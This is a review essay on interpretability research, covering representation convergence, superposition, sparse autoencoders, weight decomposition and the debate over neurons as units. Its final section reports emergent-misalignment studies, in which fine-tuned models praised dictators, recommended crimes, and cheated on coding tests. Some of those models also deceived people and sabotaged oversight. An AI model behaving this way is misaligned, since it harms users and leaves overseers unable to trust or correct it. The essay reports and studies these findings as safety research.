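Researchers can also compare whole representations without identifying any features or circuits. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. The paper suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

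The main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The score for a photograph of a lighthouse, for example, compares the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly to it with the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption. If three of those captions belong to images in the first group, the score is 0.3. The final score is the average over all 1,024 items for the pair of layers, one from each model, that agrees best. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 for a given pair of layers. Better language models tended to score higher with vision models.

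Other measures compare the similarities among all the examples, not just the nearest ones. A popular one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such measures favour large models even when there is nothing to find. If two layers contain only random noise, with d activations each, their CKA on n examples is about

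d/(n + d).

With 1,024 examples and 4,096 activations, two unrelated layers would score about 0.8. Deeper models have a further advantage because the best score is picked from more pairs of layers.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeating the whole calculation many times. Let τ be the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. A real score s then becomes

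(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if τ is 0.30. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which examples are neighbours, though not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

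*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison mixes the question of whether models agree locally or globally with the question of whether they agree on relations or on exact distances. To measure global agreement on relations, it found the shortest network of links connecting all 1,024 examples in each model, then counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction, this agreement also increased with ability. But when a shared link counted for only 37% if the two models' distances for it differed by 1%, agreement fell to about 6% of its previous level.

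The result on distances is convincing, but the evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks. The shortest network always links each example to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may be why the score meant to measure global agreement had a correlation of 0.97 with the nearest-neighbour score.

Even the local agreement may be coarse. Among 1,024 varied images, the closest match to a picture of a car may be another vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections, where a vision model might find a car in the same pose and a language model might find a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which was still far above chance. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data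 kept their high agreement. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models remained stable.

After these corrections, the models therefore converge only on a rough sorting of the world into categories, such as cars and lighthouses. Koepke and colleagues also found that the improvement from using better language models levels off among recent ones.

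The training objective matters too. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million weights agreed more closely with vision models than a language model with 72 billion did (0.184 against 0.154). The small model learned from text accompanying web images, but not by predicting the next word. Its training data cannot fully explain the result, because the text half of CLIP learned from similar text and scored only 0.124.

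None of these scores measures agreement with reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the statistical structure of the world is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Models might also agree with each other because people wrote the captions and chose what to photograph.

### Is agreement greater in more abstract descriptions?

These results suggest that models are more similar in their algorithms and broad categories than in their particular neurons and heads, as Hu and colleagues also point out. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a description that omits details fits more models. "Uses attention" is true of every transformer and explains almost nothing, the kind of looseness Kitcher warned against. The scores for different levels are also not comparable, because the 1% for neurons is a share above a threshold, while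 the 0.70 for features is a correlation obtained after the best possible fit on selected pairs. A fair test would compare several levels in the same models, each against its own chance baseline, and check whether the more abstract description still predicts anything, such as which sentences a model will get wrong. Bali and colleagues come closest to this test by comparing heads with the residual stream in the same retrained models.

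Algorithms can also differ between models. GPT-2 and Pythia use different algorithms to complete the sentence about John and Mary, and Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method for clock arithmetic than small networks trained only on that task. Researchers can sensibly look for general principles in abstract descriptions, but they still have to test each principle on models with different designs and data.

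### Towards a theory of what generalises

Trott argues that the field needs a theory of when a finding about one model should hold in another, and proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

- function: they do the same job;
- development: they appear at the same stage of training;
- position: they occupy similar layers;
- relations: they interact with other components in the same way;
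- configuration: they correspond to similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott thinks that two mechanisms only need to share a function to count as the same, but that further correspondences make it more likely that they are. The 1-back heads develop similarly across models, but their positions match poorly. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, likewise argues that universality involves several questions with different answers.

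Trott also suggests that mechanisms are likely to recur across models if they are simple, help with the training objective, and can be defined in terms of tokens. For example, looking at the previous word helps almost any model predict the next one. A mechanism for deception is less likely to recur by this standard, because people defined deception for their own purposes. So far, the proposal is mainly a way of classifying results. Trott hopes it will lead to a family tree of models that predicts which of them share a mechanism. The proposal could pass the test of predicting new findings only after that happens.

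One objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model, so nobody will need to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need concepts to make sense of what the tools find. A stronger reply for safety is that developers can check a tool only on models they already understand, so trusting it on a new model assumes that the new model works similarly enough to the old ones.

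### Models that keep changing

Gurnee, Tigges, Trott, Bali and their colleagues all studied fairly small transformers that had only learned to predict text, and compared models that shared a design and training data. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares a wider range of models by how they distribute their attention over 850 documents, after removing the effect of a word's position.

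| Relation between the two models | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-trained version | 0.97 |
| Same family and data, different size | 0.89 |
| Same design and size, different random seed | 0.82 |
| Same design, different laboratories | 0.79 |
| Different laboratories, data and tokenisers | 0.76 |

Models still agree quite a lot even when they have little else in common. Training a model to follow instructions seems to change its attention less than retraining it from a different random seed, though the models with different seeds were compared on longer texts. But two models that attend to the same words can still use them differently.

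It is less clear whether such findings will hold for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. A circuit usually explains how a model chooses one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Two such models could use the same circuits at every step and still arrive at different plans, because one unlikely token early on can change what follows.

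Models other than transformers would be an even harder test. Mamba and RWKV have no attention heads of the usual kind, so researchers could look in them for the function of a 1-back head but not for the head itself. In 2025, Michaelov and colleagues studied six training runs each of a transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV model, and these runs would make such a comparison possible. According to Bali and colleagues, however, studies with several training runs have mostly compared behaviour. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

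Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Developers may be able to limit how much models differ. When Bali and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the attention heads became considerably more similar from one run to the next. Their largest model had only 124 million weights, but if the effect holds for large models, developers could choose training settings partly to keep earlier interpretability findings valid.

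## Experiments and disputes about the basic unit of interpretability

Chemists could draw up a periodic table because they had elements. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier defined an element as a substance that nobody had managed to break down further. His list of 33 wrongly included heat and light, as well as lime, which later chemists found was a compound. But chemists who split water by different methods always got hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportions, and fewer than a hundred elements make up millions of compounds. The equivalent for neural networks would be a unit that researchers find whichever method they use, and that many different behaviours share. The main candidates are neurons, directions in activation space, and pieces of the weights.

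### Superposition

Early researchers studied single neurons but lost confidence in them because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron in concluding that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

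The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose two neurons have to represent whether a text mentions cats, cars or taxes. The network can give each subject its own direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

cats = (1, 0), cars = (−½, √3/2), taxes = (−½, −√3/2).

A later layer can check for a subject by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that subject's direction and adding the results. For a text about cats alone, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for cats and −½ each for cars and taxes. The −½ is interference, which the network can remove by treating negative readings as zero. A text about cats and cars produces (½, √3/2), so both subjects read as ½ instead of 1. A text about all three produces (0, 0), so the information is lost.

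Superposition works only if features seldom occur together. If three subjects each appear independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of texts, compared with half of texts if each subject appears in 50%. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks and found the same pattern. When features were rare enough, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, arranged in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Large models have far more room, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically interfere by only about 0.016.

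Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. In the earlier network, one neuron responds to the sum of temperature and humidity and the other to their difference. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the network stores only two features.

The example with cats, cars and taxes also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that features are directions and that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of them. The hypothesis assumes both that a later layer can compute each feature's value by multiplying and adding, and that the activations are exactly the sum of all the features, with nothing left over or counted twice. The first assumption can be true without the second. Suppose a model represents separately that an animal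 is large, is grey and has a trunk. A later layer can detect elephants by adding up these three values, so "elephant" has a direction too. But a list of features containing "elephant" as well as the three attributes would count the same activations twice, so researchers have to decide which of them are the features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do use superposition, researchers have to work out the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a second network. It turns a list of activations a into a much longer list f, which contains the strength of each entry in a dictionary of candidate features, and then rebuilds the activations from f:

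f = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one candidate feature and has a length of 1. Gradient descent adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce the loss

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many entries at once, with λ setting the balance. Some newer versions drop the second term and simply keep the k strongest entries. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and try to name it. By 2024, Anthropic had trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

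The loss rewards short lists, which are not always the lists the network uses. Suppose a network stores "red" and "round" in perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Two separate entries incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry for "red and round", pointing halfway between them, has a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. If red things in the data are often round, training can favour the combined entry even though the network handles colour and shape separately.

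### Different dictionaries for the same model

In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries are basic units. They first moved entries from a large dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same model. Some carried information that the small dictionary lacked, while others were finer versions of entries it already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. It split the entry for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Because small dictionaries were incomplete and large ones contained compounds, there was no natural size at which to stop.

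Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared between runs, so several different dictionaries can fit the same network, as is also true of circuits. Autoencoders trained with the penalty in the formula above were more consistent than those that keep the k strongest entries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations but not a list of the features a model really uses.

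Some features do not lie along a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line of text as a position along a curve, and uses that position to determine when to start a new line. A sparse autoencoder splits such a curve into separate features, each active over a range of counts, and the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Researchers at the AI start-up Goodfire described a shift from sparse autoencoders towards studying this kind of geometry in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast.

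A subspace, such as the plane that contains a circle, may be a more stable unit than any direction inside it. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane describe the circle equally well, so two dictionaries could have no direction in common and still span the same plane. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found rotations between training runs of small transformers, which fits this idea. But larger subspaces also explain less, and the space of all activations, though perfectly stable, explains nothing.

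### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

Interpretability researchers often excuse such disagreements by calling their field "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who argued in 1962 that sciences develop in phases. At first, researchers agree on hardly anything. Then they settle on a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution, and use it to solve puzzles. Kuhn called this phase normal science. Results that do not fit the paradigm accumulate until the field enters a crisis and questions its basic assumptions. If a new paradigm handles these anomalies better, researchers adopt it and normal science resumes.

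Interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey argued in June 2025 that his field has always had a paradigm (*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*). The field took from neuroscience the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread across many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. It also took methods from neuroscience. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the images that most excite a neuron, and neuroscientists have long burned, cooled or stimulated parts of brains to see what changes.

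Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes two "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that neurons in image networks detect recognisable things, but then got stuck on polysemantic neurons, which neuroscientists had known about since perhaps 1998. The second began in 2022 with superposition and sparse autoencoders, and Sharkey thinks it entered its own crisis in 2025. Its anomalies include the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, dictionary entries that split as the dictionary grows, and features with several dimensions. He considers a study by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind the last straw, because sparse autoencoders had proved disappointing on practical tasks. DeepMind's team then moved away from full reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

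Sharkey concedes that his conclusion depends on treating interpretability as a branch of neuroscience, and that as a branch of machine learning it could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic. The neuroscience comparison is also difficult because, for Kuhn, a paradigm rests on an achievement impressive enough to end most arguments about fundamentals. Neuroscience has no such achievement for large networks of cells, and Jonas and Kording could not recover the workings of a simple processor with its methods. Interpretability may have inherited a set of habits without a theory that works. The word "paradigm" is also so loose that almost any field can be said to have one. The philosopher Margaret Masterman counted at least 21 senses of it in Kuhn's book. Sharkey's practical claim matters more for consolidation. He argues that better autoencoders will not remove the anomalies because activations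 are the wrong thing to decompose.

### Decomposing the weights

Sharkey proposes to treat mechanisms, which are pieces of a network's weights, as the basic units. A network does not need all its mechanisms at once. If one piece of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it on a text about taxes without changing the output. Parameter decomposition therefore writes the weights as a sum

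W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

There are infinitely many ways to divide a network's weights into pieces. Researchers look for one in which the pieces add up to the original weights, any one input needs as few pieces as possible, and each piece is as simple as possible. Together, these conditions approximate the shortest description of how the network handles its data, which is much closer to consolidation than a penalty on active entries is.

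Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Sharkey published a practical version in 2025, called stochastic parameter decomposition. It works as follows:

1. Split each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction.
2. For each input, let a small extra network estimate the importance g of each piece, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount.
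4. Adjust the pieces and the estimates so that the output hardly changes, the pieces still add up to the original weights, and the importances are as low as possible.
5. Group pieces that tend to be important together into mechanisms.

The random numbers are meant to ensure that a piece counts as unimportant only if the output is preserved when that piece shrinks along with many other unimportant pieces, in any combination.

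In this scheme, a feature is any property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, which would give the field the definition of a feature it has lacked. The scheme also limits splitting, because the pieces must add up to a fixed set of weights, whereas an autoencoder can always have more entries. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. Goodfire has since applied a method called VPD to a language model. In the MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer and process each word's activations separately, the method found fewer active pieces than there are neurons, as Linsefors (2026) notes in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. If those layers relied heavily on superposition, one would expect more pieces than neurons.

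Sharkey wrote in June 2025 that the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show that the anomalies disappear. Two further problems seem likely to persist. Researchers must choose how much weight to give each condition, and different choices could produce different pieces, just as different dictionary sizes produce different features. The method also judges importance on a sample of inputs, so mechanisms for behaviour absent from the sample will look unimportant.

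### Cammarata's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped convince the field that neurons were tangled, first at OpenAI and in work with Chris Olah. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake, that researchers can study most neurons directly, and that what Sharkey calls the first wave therefore ended for no good reason.

The essay also re-examines the original evidence. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report. In another famous example, a circuit in InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah assumed that the network was storing the car in this combination so that later neurons could recover it, much as the later layer recovers "cats" in the example above. Cammarata now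 reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were in the retrained one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition implies that a network with too few neurons should start to combine unrelated things. Instead, the smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for particular cars in larger versions. This is better evidence than the reinterpreted examples because the two explanations predict different results.

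Other work on image networks suggests that individual neurons are not the best basic unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. It also mentions later experiments in which superposition across the network's parallel branches was much more significant than expected. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older network, the directions along which activations vary most gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons.

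Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up new concepts during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the combination arbitrary. Recursive generalization is a candidate for a general principle because this one process would account for many odd mixtures. But people are good at finding links, and a chain of two or three steps can connect almost any pair of ideas. The explanation is convincing when researchers have watched the neuron develop. If they have only the finished neuron, they need a baseline, such as how often people find an equally good link between randomly chosen concepts.

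### The 90% figure

The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" mainly do one job, though many also do minor related ones. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the other 2–4%. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two single-job poles.

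The figure depends heavily on how one judges a neuron's job. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as "one thing", since a neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Tool errors also affect the figure. One tool used only the preceding text, so it classed some activations of a Titanic neuron as unrelated when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata examined small samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. He kept a number in the essay because early readers wanted one, but he advises against treating it as precise.

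In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standard have all changed since then, so the rise to 90% does not measure how much cleaner networks have become. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria researchers use to say that a unit has a single meaning, including that it responds to a coherent set of inputs, fits a short description, and plays one causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another.

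### Tests on language models

Some evidence for neurons as the basic unit predates the essay. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reported that neurons gave about as compact and accurate an account of the subject-verb agreement circuit as learned features did.

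*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate what an MLP layer computes. It found that many transcoder features duplicated single neurons, with the same inputs, outputs and activity. The other features varied between training runs, although many of them represented interpretable concepts that no neuron did. These results suggest a link with the instability that Paulo and Belrose found, since the features that recur across runs may owe a lot to the model's existing neurons.

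In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a different model, so their results do not test the 90% figure. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which other parts of the network drive each neuron and which parts use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that was far more important than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second role for tornadoes.

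They then had AI agents describe neurons in plain language and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation of this kind could repair. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions can predict how neurons respond to new inputs.

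*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by an outside group, repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and counted the neurons each model still needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that are not mixtures of experts. Goodfire's model looked less sparse when inneratom-ai included a shared expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% under a more efficient one.

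In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet checked this on Goodfire's model. By the end of November, it had not published its planned test of the 90% figure, in which it will label neurons itself.

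*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by the Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026), provides the most useful independent support. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and one of the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, though most of them represented related concepts.

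### Where superposition might remain

Linsefors offers a way to reconcile the two sides. She expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the stream has to compress far more than the neurons do. She also argues that interference would produce too much noise if the neurons also computed with overlapping features. If she is right, no single basic unit suits a whole transformer. Neurons might suit the MLP layers, but the residual stream would still need directions or subspaces.

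*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* similarly treats neurons, learned features, circuits and the geometry of whole populations of neurons as compatible descriptions at different scales. Chemists also use both atoms and molecules, but they know exactly which atoms make up a molecule. Interpretability researchers do not yet have a comparable rule for getting from neurons to a curve that represents character counts.

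### The reception of the essay

Cammarata's essay drew unusual attention for a piece about neurons. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI had also been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

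*Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review report includes three specialists outside Goodfire who were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

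The November measurements are partial evidence against the charge that the essay is a hunch. Hilton's objection is harder to answer, because labelling the parts of a network does not explain what they do together. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, an account of how the model produced a single word would be about 286,000 lines long. If Cammarata's claim is true, researchers would have a reliable vocabulary, but they would still need general statements about how neurons combine.

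Safety work also depends on the cases these measurements cover least well. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Neuron descriptions are most accurate for strong activations on ordinary text. An average loss increase of 2.9% could hide a large change in some rare behaviour, and a neuron's rare second role might be the one that matters for safety.

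Neurons have nevertheless been of some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training a new tool. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had trained into a model and hidden. The clearest result for a safety decision was that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared to hide cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the model's failure to answer would therefore have reason to examine the model's internals before releasing its weights.

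## Experiments on whether alignment failures share a cause

Experiments since 2025 have shown that teaching a language model one narrow bad habit can make it misbehave much more widely. Theories of reward hacking explain why a coding assistant might edit its tests, but not why learning to do so could change its answers to questions about politics or money. If many failures result from a single change inside a model, one principle might explain them, and developers might be able to prevent them together.

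### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, called it emergent misalignment, and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how broad the change was.

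In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and the reason for writing the code seemed to matter.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that emergent misalignment isn't specific to training on code. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on bad advice in one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The results were much the same for models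 without safety training.

Wang and colleagues also found the effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they took the result as a sign that general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

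Reward hacking has less consistent effects. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to cheat during reinforcement learning can lead to emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's experiments, models that learned to cheat on real coding problems deceived people and sabotaged oversight more, but scored 0% on the test for broad misalignment. Learning to cheat may therefore make some models dishonest only in related ways and others generally malicious.

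### A shared direction and a toxic persona

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for a common cause inside the models. They compared models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice and found a direction in each model's activation space associated with misaligned answers. The directions from different models had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Removing the direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in others. However, *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that all of these models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family.

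Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries. They picked the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then added each entry's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. They named the entry with the strongest effect on misalignment "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

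A rise in the activity of the toxic persona entry could give a developer reason to check the training data before releasing a model. The entry became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the test for misalignment. The test first detected the problem when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The entry also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems but passed the same test.

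Wang and colleagues easily reversed misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Fine-tuning the model on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

A later study, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), found that training on bad advice also makes some features less active, many of them related to answering questions and giving practical advice. Restoring the one that had weakened most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. Weakening such features in the original GPT-4o mostly did little harm, so losing them probably removes a protection rather than causing the misbehaviour by itself. If so, the common cause has at least two parts.

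*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) offers some evidence of shared circuits as well. It studied three copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad advice (medical, financial or sports). Haseeb and Tahir ranked the attention heads in each copy by their connection with misalignment, and three heads were among the top five in all three copies. When they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers had less effect. But all three copies started with identical weights, which makes it much more likely that they would use the same heads.

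### The persona account

The best-known candidate for a principle behind these results concerns personas, the characters that a language model can enact. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set it out for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, noting that others had proposed the idea before. To predict text written by and about many people, a model has to learn how different kinds of people behave. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which answers users. Training on an answer y to a request x will therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

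On this view, training revises a model's odds about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a malicious one. If malicious programmers put a flaw in half of their answers and conscientious ones in 5%, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After three such answers, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asks for flawed code, both kinds of programmer will supply it, so the odds don't change. The example shows how the principle works, though Marks and colleagues think that treating all training as this kind of revision goes somewhat too far.

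This one principle covers results that otherwise seem unrelated:

- A programmer who secretly inserts flaws is probably untrustworthy in other ways, which would explain emergent misalignment.
- A coding assistant that cheats on its tests is probably dishonest, which would explain why reward hacking leads to deception.
- Flawed code for a security course is no evidence of bad character. Developers use this in "inoculation prompting", where they change the training requests to ask for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.
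- A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a writer from the nineteenth century might.
- An Anthropic model that was running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Most of the characters it had learned from were human.

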